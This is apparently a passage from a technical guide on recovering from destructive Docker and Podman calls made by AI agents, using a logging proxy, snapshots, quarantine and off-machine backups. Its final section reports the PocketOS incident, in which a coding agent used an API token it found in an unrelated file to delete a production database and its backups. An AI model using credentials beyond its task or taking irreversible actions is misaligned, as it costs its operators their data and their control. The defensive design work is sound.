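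Docker's documentation of a similar command, `docker compose rm`, includes the warning "Any data which is not in a volume is lost". Which data was in a volume isn't always clear from the log. In the Docker forum thread *Volume deleted somehow?*, a developer found a MySQL database empty after running `docker-compose down` without the `-v` option. The named volume still existed. The developer had mounted a custom settings file over MySQL's main one, and MySQL had stopped storing its data in the volume, probably writing it to the container's writable layer instead.

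The developer normally stopped the containers without removing them, so the mistake had gone unnoticed. A log of that create request would have shown a correctly mounted volume. Until a container is removed, the daemon can list the changed files in its writable layer, and that list would probably have revealed the problem.

### Deleted images

The response to an image deletion distinguishes between "Untagged" and "Deleted". If it contains only "Untagged", the image is still on the machine and needs only its tag back. If the daemon deleted the image, the administrator can download it again as long as the log contains its registry digest, the registry still has it and the administrator has access. For the Ubuntu image in session `s42`, this takes two calls:

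```
POST /v1.54/images/create?fromImage=ubuntu@sha256:4f0b...
POST /v1.54/images/ubuntu@sha256:4f0b.../tag?repo=ubuntu&tag=24.04
```

The second call is needed because the daemon ignores the `tag` parameter when it pulls by digest. Pulling `ubuntu:24.04` by its tag is simpler but might fetch a newer image. Leaving out both the tag and the digest would download every version of the image in the registry.

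A digest doesn't help if the agent built the image locally and nobody pushed it. The administrator can rebuild the image if the Dockerfile and source files still exist. A rebuild soon after the deletion may reuse the builder's cache and produce the same layers. A later rebuild may include newer base images and packages, so the image can behave differently even with the same Dockerfile.

The log can also help locate surviving copies of an image. The entry for an earlier push shows which registry received the image. If the image arrived through `docker load`, the proxy may have stored the archive.

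### Undoing `docker compose down -v`

An agent works on a project called `shop`, which has three containers, one network and one database volume. The container `web` depends on `api`, which depends on `db`. The agent runs `docker compose down -v` to get a clean restart.

Without `-v`, `docker compose down` removes the project's containers and networks. With `-v`, it also removes the named volumes declared in the Compose file and any anonymous volumes attached to the containers. Docker notes that Compose never removes networks and volumes declared as external.

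According to the source code of version 2.32.4, in Docker's *down.go*, Compose takes the services down in reverse order of dependency. It stops each container and then deletes it. Once the containers are gone, it removes the networks and volumes in parallel. An illustrative log, with shortened IDs and without the read-only calls, looks like this:

```
15:02:10.114 POST   /v1.54/containers/a91c/stop          204   web
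15:02:11.020 DELETE /v1.54/containers/a91c?force=1&v=1   204   web
15:02:11.067 POST   /v1.54/containers/58de/stop          204   api
15:02:11.902 DELETE /v1.54/containers/58de?force=1&v=1   204   api
15:02:11.951 POST   /v1.54/containers/c3f7/stop          204   db
15:02:13.340 DELETE /v1.54/containers/c3f7?force=1&v=1   204   db
15:02:13.402 DELETE /v1.54/networks/e70b                 204   shop_default
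15:02:13.405 DELETE /v1.54/volumes/shop_dbdata?force=1   204
```

The number of mutating calls is

```
3 stops + 3 container removals + 1 network removal + 1 volume removal = 8
```

The number of calls can be misleading in other projects. If `api` had an anonymous volume, the daemon would delete it while handling the container's DELETE request, so the log would still contain eight calls. A service's `pre_stop` hook (a command that Compose runs before stopping a container) adds calls to the log.

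Assuming that the proxy also logged the creation of everything in the project, the administrator can write an inverse for each call, starting with the last one:

| Step | Inverse request | What it reverses | What remains missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `POST /volumes/create` for `shop_dbdata` | Volume removal | The entire database |
| 2 | `POST /networks/create` for `shop_default` | Network removal | Original network ID |
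| 3 | `POST /containers/create?name=shop-db-1` | Removal of `db` | Writable layer, old output and original ID |
| 4 | `POST /containers/{new ID}/start` | Stop of `db` | Memory and open connections |
| 5 | `POST /containers/create?name=shop-api-1` | Removal of `api` | As for `db` |
| 6 | `POST /containers/{new ID}/start` | Stop of `api` | As for `db` |
| 7 | `POST /containers/create?name=shop-web-1` | Removal of `web` | As for `db` |
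| 8 | `POST /containers/{new ID}/start` | Stop of `web` | As for `db` |

The request bodies come from the original create calls and should keep the labels that Compose added, because Compose uses them to recognise its own objects. If a restored network lacks the right labels, the next `docker compose up` may fail.

All eight requests can succeed even though the database is gone. The administrator should stop after step 3 and look for a backup. Many database images create a new, empty database when they start with an empty volume. If `web` then starts, customers could place orders in the empty database, and someone would later have to merge those orders with the backup.

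If the Compose file and its variables haven't changed, `docker compose up --no-start` is an easier way to recreate the objects without starting them. The log is more useful if the agent edited the file before running `down`, or if the containers came from an older version of the file.

Without `-v`, there would have been seven mutating calls, and the volume would have survived. The new `db` container would mount it with the database intact, provided the data was in the volume.

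### Containers older than the log

Suppose the administrator installed the proxy last week, but the `shop` project has been running for a year. The log contains the same eight calls but none of the create requests. The information has to come from elsewhere:

| Information | If logging began first | If the containers came first |
|---|---|---|
| Container names, images and labels | Create requests | The daemon's events, if someone saved them |
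| Environment variables, mounts and limits | Create requests | Compose file, if it still matches |
| Network settings | Create request | Compose's inspection of the network just before removal |
| Volume driver and labels | Create request | Compose file |
| Database contents | Not in the log | Not in the log |

The network is easier to restore than the containers, because Compose inspects each network before deleting it, and a proxy that keeps inspection responses will have the full settings. For containers, the same version of Compose requests only a list, which omits environment variables and other details that an inspection would include. The list does include labels, and Compose's own labels give the path of the Compose file. If that file is under version control, the administrator can retrieve the version from before the agent's session.

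A container that somebody started by hand a year ago may have no such file, so the administrator would have to rely on shell history, documentation or a colleague's memory. This is easy to avoid by having a script inspect every existing container, image, network and volume when the proxy goes into service and save the results with the log. The inventory usually takes up little space and provides a starting point for reversing later deletions, although it contains no data from volumes.

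### Dependencies between restored objects

The administrator should restore images first, then networks and volumes, and then containers. Container creation fails if the image is missing. If a volume is missing, the daemon creates an empty one without the original labels or driver options, which is harder to notice. If the administrator then sends the logged request for that volume, the daemon returns the new one, still without the labels.

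If a container uses another container's volumes through `VolumesFrom`, or its network, the administrator has to recreate the other container first. The dependent container's logged request may contain the other container's old ID, so the administrator needs a table of old and new IDs and has to replace each old ID before sending the request.

Reversing one call from the middle of a log is risky because later calls may depend on it. If the agent renamed `db` to `db-old` and then created a container that connects to `db-old`, undoing only the rename would break the new container.

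### Later changes by other people

On a shared daemon, colleagues continue to work between the agent's mistake and the repair. An inverse call can then conflict with something they have done, and the daemon doesn't always report the conflict:

| Attempted reversal | What a colleague has done meanwhile | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rename `web-old` back to `web` | Created another container named `web` | 409; nothing changes |
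| Recreate the network `shop_default` | Created a network with that name | Error; nothing changes |
| Recreate the volume `shop_dbdata` | Created a volume with that name | Success; the daemon returns the colleague's volume |
| Move `app:latest` back to the old image | Moved the tag to a newer build | Success; the newer build loses the tag |

A container's name can be reused as soon as the container is renamed or removed. A test in Docker's *rename_test.go* renames a container and then starts a new one under the old name. Trying to restore the first container's name would then cause a visible conflict. Deleting the new container to resolve that conflict would be a serious mistake for an undo script.

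Daemons that support API version 1.44 or later always return an error for duplicate network names. Volume and tag conflicts are more dangerous because the requests succeed. A restored `db` container could start writing to a colleague's volume with no sign of a problem in the responses.

Before each inverse call, the script should therefore check that the object is still as the agent's call left it. If `app:latest` no longer points to the agent's build, somebody has moved the tag since, and a person should decide what to do. The object can still change between the check and the inverse call. Updates to cluster volumes in Swarm mode must include a version number, which prevents conflicting writes. Ordinary containers, networks and volumes have no equivalent, so it is safest to stop the agent and ask colleagues to pause their work during the repair.

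### Why replaying the log backwards can cause damage

Undoing a session by sending the inverse of each logged call, newest first, can delete data that was added later. Suppose an agent created the volume `testdata` on Monday and colleagues have stored their test results there since. The inverse of creating a volume is deleting it, so undoing Monday's session on Friday would also delete those results. The log doesn't show that the results exist, because programs write to a volume without API calls.

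Replaying a log backwards can also run programs again. Suppose the agent ran `docker compose up` and `docker compose down` five times while testing the `shop` project. The log contains three stops for each `down`, and the inverse of a stop is a start:

```
5 cycles x 3 containers = 15 unnecessary starts
```

If `api` sends pending emails or changes the database's structure when it starts, it does so five more times. The five cycles may still have left no containers or networks to remove.

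It is better to compare the state before the session with the current state and correct only the differences. A script could follow this outline:

```
before  = objects and settings at the start of the session
now     = objects and settings reported by the daemon

for each difference between before and now:
  if the agent's calls don't explain it:      leave it alone
  if someone else has changed the object:     ask a person
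  if the correction would delete anything:    ask a person
  otherwise:                                  apply the correction

start containers only after a person has checked the data
```

For the five cycles, the script would find that nothing has changed and send no requests. For `docker compose down -v`, it would find five missing objects and restore them in dependency order. It can calculate the earlier state from the inventory and the logged calls, as long as no client bypassed the proxy.

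The script should wait for each response before sending the next request. Until Docker fixed the bug in version 29.10.1 in November 2026, removing a network could fail with a message about "active endpoints" that no longer existed, if containers on it had restarted or disconnected during other network operations.

The repair also needs its own record. If the administrator sends the requests through a proxy endpoint reserved for repairs, the log shows that a person, not the agent, created the new containers. Otherwise, an administrator making a second repair could mistake the first for more of the agent's work.

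## Saving data before a deletion is passed on

When an agent's request to delete the volume `shop_dbdata` reaches the proxy, the database's files are still on the disk. The proxy can hold the request, copy the files, and then forward the request to the daemon. To the agent, this looks like a slow deletion. The log entry points to the copy, which someone can use to restore the database.

*Parallax* (2026), a security design for AI agents, requires the system to save the affected resource before any destructive action, such as a file deletion or a database write. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a database proxy that saves the rows about to change, runs the agent's statement and notes which rows it affected, all in one transaction, so either every step takes effect or none does. The Engine API has no transactions, so a socket proxy has to copy the data and forward the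 deletion as separate steps, and it needs a plan for a failure between them.

### The procedure

```
on a request that would destroy data:
  log the request and hold it
  targets = every object that the call would delete
  for each target:
    hold other calls that would use it
    save its inspection
    stop or pause anything that still writes to it
    copy or snapshot its data
    check the copy and log where it is
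  if every copy succeeded:
    forward the request and log the response
  otherwise:
    delete partial copies and restart what was stopped
    refuse the request and alert a person
```

The request path doesn't always show everything that will be deleted. If a request to delete a container includes `v=1`, the container's anonymous volumes are deleted too, and the proxy has to inspect the container to get their names. The proxy can refuse prune calls, or list the unused objects itself and treat each one as a separate deletion. A container started with `--rm` is removed without a deletion request, so the proxy has nothing to hold. It could turn that setting off in the create request and remove the container later, but this is hardly worth the trouble for ordinary test containers.

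Docker will not delete a named volume while any container uses it, even a stopped one. The proxy should check for such containers first, or it may copy 20 GB for a request that the daemon then rejects. Podman's native API can force the removal of a volume together with its containers, and in that case the proxy has to stop those containers before it copies anything.

An unchecked copy is not much better than none, so the proxy should at least confirm that it read the whole archive, write everything to disk, and store a hash with the log entry.

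If a copy fails, the proxy should refuse the deletion. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) applies a similar rule in a system that classifies agents' actions by how reversible they are. A saved copy makes an action count as reversible only if the system confirms the copy before the call. If the copy fails, the action keeps its original class, and by default the agent has to ask for approval. The proxy Guo and colleagues built also rejects any request it can't make reversible.

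The most likely cause of a failed copy is a full disk, which is also a common reason for deleting volumes. An agent that reads "no space left on device" will probably look for something else to delete. An error such as "Not deleted: the backup failed and an administrator has been told" gives it less reason to do so.

The program that makes the copies belongs between the filtering proxy and the daemon. If it came before the filter, it would copy data for requests that the filter then refuses. It also has to make API calls that the agent shouldn't be allowed to make, such as downloading a directory from a container, so the agent's filter rules must not apply to its requests.

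### What each method saves

| Method | What it saves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Settings, mounts, networks and labels | All files and memory |
| Commit | The writable layer and some settings, as an image | Volumes, bind mounts, memory, network settings and resource limits |
| Container export | The container's whole filesystem, as one archive | Settings, volumes, bind mounts and memory |
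| Volume archive | The files in one volume | The volume's labels and driver options |
| Filesystem snapshot | All files on one filesystem, or part of it, at one moment | Memory, and files stored elsewhere |
| Process checkpoint | The memory and state of running programs | Files, unless the tool saves them too, and the far end of network connections |

An inspection takes milliseconds and a few kilobytes, so the proxy should save one before every deletion, whichever other method it uses.

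`docker commit` turns a container's writable layer into a new image, which is useful when the agent has spent an hour installing tools in the container. It would not save the database in the `shop` project's `db` container, because Docker leaves the data in mounted volumes out of a commit. A volume is a separate directory that the kernel mounts over a path in the container, so the database's writes never reach the writable layer. Podman's `--include-volumes` option, off by default, appears to add only the mount points to the image's settings, so anyone relying on it to save data should test it first.

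A committed image also stays on the daemon that the agent uses, where one `docker image prune --all` can delete it, so the proxy has to save it as an archive somewhere else. Debian's package notes list the Podman commands for saving images, containers and volumes before wiping Podman's storage.

**Volume archives.** The Engine API has no call for exporting a volume. The proxy can instead create a helper container that mounts the volume, and download the mounted directory as a tar archive:

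```
POST   /v1.54/containers/create?name=capture-1042
       {"Image": "ubuntu:24.04",
        "HostConfig": {"Binds": ["shop_dbdata:/capture:ro"]}}
GET    /v1.54/containers/capture-1042/archive?path=/capture
DELETE /v1.54/containers/capture-1042
```

The helper doesn't have to start. Its mount path should be one that doesn't exist in the image, because Docker by default copies the image's files at that path into an empty volume.

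Podman can save a volume with `podman volume export`, which has also worked from the remote client since Podman 5.6. Restoring it with `podman volume import` needs more care, because an agent may have written the files. Releasebot's *Podman Release Notes* (2026) list a flaw, fixed in version 6.1.2 in September, that let an archive with crafted symbolic links overwrite files on the host during an import. Until version 6.2.0, imported volumes could also get the wrong permissions when a container mounted them.

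**Snapshots.** A copy-on-write filesystem such as ZFS or Btrfs writes new data to free blocks instead of overwriting the old ones. A snapshot only has to keep the old blocks from being reused, so it takes about as long for a large volume as for a small one. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 100 milliseconds for snapshots with Btrfs or LVM (Linux's disk volume manager), and 100 milliseconds to 10 seconds for copying a directory.

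For the `s42` daemon, the administrator could put `/home/agentd/.local/share/docker/volumes` on its own ZFS dataset. One snapshot would then cover every named volume. To restore `shop_dbdata`, the administrator would copy only that volume's directory out of the snapshot. ZFS can allow an account to take snapshots but not destroy them, which suits a proxy well.

Snapshots taken every 15 minutes also allow recovery from a `DROP TABLE` typed in a database shell or a script that empties a directory, except for changes made since the last snapshot. A proxy that copies data only when it sees a deletion request misses both.

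**Checkpoints.** A process checkpoint, usually made with CRIU on Linux, saves a running program's memory so that it can resume from the same point. Guo and colleagues freeze a Podman container, make a CRIU checkpoint and a ZFS snapshot, and let the container run again. They accept the result only if every part succeeded. Dong and colleagues explain why memory and files belong together. Restoring only the files leaves the program's memory referring to contents that no longer exist, while restoring only the memory leaves the program working with files that have changed since the checkpoint.

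Checkpoints are useful for agents that try several solutions and return to an earlier state, which both systems were built for. They are rarely worth making before a deletion, because a database can restart from its files and a checkpoint may contain passwords and keys that the program held in memory. Images made from checkpoints are also a security risk. In September 2026, Podman stopped `podman run` from starting them because such an image could turn off all of a container's isolation, including restrictions the user had set.

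### Copying a database that is still running

A database changes several files for a single transaction. PostgreSQL, for example, first records a change in its write-ahead log and later updates the table's file. An archive program reads files one after another, so over 40 seconds it may save a table as it was at the start and the log as it was at the end. PostgreSQL may fail to start from such a copy, or it may start with damaged tables, which is worse because the damage can go unnoticed.

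Stopping the container gives the cleanest copy, because the database finishes its writes and closes its files. `docker compose down -v` stops the containers before it deletes the volumes, so nothing is writing to the files when the proxy copies them. By default, Docker kills a program that hasn't stopped within ten seconds, and a busy database may need longer, so the proxy should still check the exit code to see whether Docker killed the database.

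Pausing the container also stops the writes, but the database doesn't shut down cleanly, so the copy resembles a disk after a power failure. PostgreSQL can normally recover by replaying its log when it starts from the copy. The proxy has to pause every container that writes to the volume. If the copy takes 40 seconds, the application's queries hang for that long, and health checks may fail. A snapshot shortens the pause to a moment. If it captures all the database's files at the same instant, including the log, the proxy usually doesn't need to pause the database.

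Docker has long paused containers during a commit by default, and Podman has done so since version 6.0, according to Linuxiac's *Podman 6.0 Lands with Breaking Changes, AMD GPUs Support*. Podman's manual gives race conditions and possible security problems as the reasons for pausing. The pause protects only the writable layer, because it ends with the commit, before the proxy has copied any volume. If the committed files and the volume have to match, the proxy should itself pause the container, make both copies and then resume the container.

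A database dump is a logical copy, for example a file of SQL statements from `pg_dump`. It is consistent even if the database keeps running, and a newer version of PostgreSQL can usually load it. However, it requires a login, and large databases are slow to restore from it. `pg_dump` also leaves out user accounts, which `pg_dumpall` includes.

The larger difficulty for a proxy is that the database has already stopped when the request to delete `shop_dbdata` arrives, and can't produce a dump. The proxy would have to make the dump at the earlier request to stop `db`, before it is clear whether a deletion will follow, and most stops are harmless. Dumps are better made on a schedule. Before a deletion, the proxy should copy the stopped database's files.

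### The cost of a 20 GB volume

Suppose that `shop_dbdata` holds 20 GB and the proxy can copy 500 MB per second to a second disk:

```
20,000 MB / 500 MB per second = 40 seconds
```

Docker's command-line client normally waits for a response with no time limit. Docker's Python library times out after 60 seconds by default, which is long enough to copy 30 GB at 500 MB per second. The agent's framework may also limit how long a shell command can run, often to a minute or two. Copying 20 GB over a gigabit network, at no more than 125 MB per second, takes at least 160 seconds and would exceed many of these limits.

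If the client disconnects during the copy, the proxy should finish the copy but not forward the deletion, because the agent now treats the call as failed. The agent will probably retry, and the proxy can then reuse the copy if nothing has used the volume in the meantime.

| Method | How long the agent waits | Extra space before the deletion | Space still in use afterwards | Survives a disk failure |
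|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy to a second disk | 40 seconds | 20 GB | 20 GB | Yes, if only the first disk fails |
| Copy over a gigabit network | At least 160 seconds | 20 GB on the other machine | 20 GB on the other machine | Yes |
| Snapshot | Usually under a second | Almost none | 20 GB | No |

The snapshot looks free at first, because it shares its blocks with the volume. After the deletion it is the only thing that holds them, and the disk has no more free space than before. An agent that deletes a volume to make room will find that it hasn't. Ten such deletions a day, each kept for a week, take up

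```
10 x 7 x 20 GB = 1,400 GB
```

with either method. The proxy therefore needs a limit on total space and a rule for what to do when it is reached. Refusing further deletions is safer than discarding the oldest copies early, since an agent in a loop could otherwise push out the one copy that matters.

Guo and colleagues found that, on containers with 8 GB of files, their second snapshot, which recorded only the changes since the first, was 231 times as fast as Podman's full copy. They also take snapshots while the agent waits for its language model to respond, which hides most of the remaining delay. A proxy that takes regular snapshots could do the same.

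The best arrangement for large volumes is for the proxy to take a snapshot, forward the deletion at once, and then copy the data from the snapshot to another machine in the background. The agent waits less than a second, but the data is on a single disk until the copy is complete.

### Delaying the deletion

The proxy can also postpone a deletion. The simplest way is to refuse the agent's request and let a person delete the volume later. `docker compose down -v` then fails at its last step, after the containers have been removed, and the agent doesn't get the clean restart it was attempting.

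The proxy could instead quarantine the volume and reply with status 204, as if the daemon had deleted it. But the volume would keep its old name. If the agent then ran `docker compose up`, the new database container would mount the old data, and the agent might spend a long time looking for a bug in its own code. The quarantined volume therefore needs a different name.

Podman 6.1, released in August 2026, added a command that does this:

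```
podman volume rename shop_dbdata trash-20261205-1042-shop_dbdata
```

With the rename command, the user no longer has to create a second volume and copy the data. According to Podman (2026), the command works only with the local volume driver and only if no container, running or stopped, uses the volume. The second restriction matters little here, because an ordinary deletion also fails if a container uses the volume. Renaming an anonymous volume also turns it into a named one, which protects it from a plain `podman volume prune`, because that command has deleted only anonymous volumes since version 6.0.

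This makes quarantine practical for Podman, but the release notes list the rename as a command and mention no API endpoint for it. The proxy may therefore have to run `podman` itself, under the account that owns the volumes, which is `agentd` in the example setup. The proxy also has to hide the quarantined volumes from the agent and refuse calls that name them.

Docker has no command for renaming a volume. Codemia's *Docker volume rename or copy operation* explains that the data has to be copied to a new volume, which again takes 40 seconds. Anonymous volumes are easier to save. If the proxy removes `v=1` from the request to delete a container, they survive under random names that no later container will use. A later `docker volume prune` would delete them, so the proxy has to block or filter that call. For named volumes on Docker, it is usually better to take a snapshot and then actually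 delete the volume.

A person or a process has to empty the quarantine. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* describes how the hosting company Railway does this for its customers' volumes. The system marks a volume with a deletion date 48 hours ahead, emails the administrators and waits. If someone cancels the deletion, the system removes the date and restores the volume. It also removes the date if an error occurs, so the volume stays. However, the published code deletes a volume immediately if the request lacks certain details, such as the user who made it. A proxy should instead quarantine any deletion it can't classify.

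The script that empties the quarantine should delete volumes by exact name, because `podman volume prune --all` ignored label filters before version 6.1.0, according to Releasebot's copy of the release notes. Using it to purge only volumes labelled as quarantined would have deleted every unused volume on the machine.

Quarantined volumes can also block later work because they still count towards resource limits. In the Railway forum thread *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a user couldn't redeploy a service because the deleted volume still counted towards the storage limit. A report in Red Hat's issue tracker shows that each Podman volume takes up a lock even if no container uses it. Podman has 2,048 locks by default, which volumes share with containers and pods. If deleted volumes are quarantined, an agent that creates and deletes hundreds of test volumes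 a day could use up the locks within a week or two.

### Restoring without losing newer work

Restoring a saved copy can erase changes made since it was saved. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file after another person had also changed the file. Restoring the whole saved file brought back the original contents but erased the other person's work. Merging the versions worked when the changes were in separate paragraphs, and the procedure left overlapping changes for a person to resolve. In a similar database test, dropping a table that the agent had created left the database looking as it had before, but also deleted a row that someone else had since added.

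The administrator should therefore restore `shop_dbdata` under a new name, such as `shop_dbdata_restored`, and start a separate database container on it. If the project has been running on a database that was empty after the deletion, someone can compare the two databases and move the newer orders into the restored one before switching the project to it.

A restoration is also worth rehearsing before anyone needs it. In another Railway thread, *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a user attached a deleted database volume, which held only development data, to a service within the grace period. The system showed the volume as ready, but the user couldn't access the files, and the deletion date was still set.

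### PocketOS and backups within the agent's reach

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. The agent sent its request to the API of Railway, which hosted the database, and not to Docker. But the incident shows the risk of giving one credential access to both the data and its backups.

*Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the agent ran in the code editor Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It ran into a credential problem in the company's staging environment, which was used for testing. While looking for a workaround, it found a Railway API token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a volume without checking which environment the volume belonged to. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups. PocketOS restored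 a three-month-old backup and began to rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while customers were arriving to pick up vehicles.

Accounts of what happened to the backups differ. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes the founder's complaint that Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so they were deleted with it. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's explanation that the deletion also applied to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Either way, PocketOS couldn't use them when it needed them. Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, which neither the agent nor the customer controlled, and later recovered all the data.

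At the time, Railway's 48-hour grace period already covered deletions through the dashboard, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a database volume in the same way earlier that month, and a Railway employee explained the difference in the thread *Postgress volume lost*. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the delay to the API and to the backups. A client can similarly bypass a quarantine in a socket proxy if it can still reach the daemon by another route.

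For session `s42`, the copies therefore can't be kept in the workspace, in a volume or image on the agent's daemon, or in any storage service whose credentials the agent could find. Snapshots and quarantined volumes on the same machine protect well against mistakes, because the agent has no ordinary command that destroys them. They protect less well against a hostile agent that gains access to `agentd`'s files or to root, so at least one copy should be on another machine, under the same add-only rule as the log.
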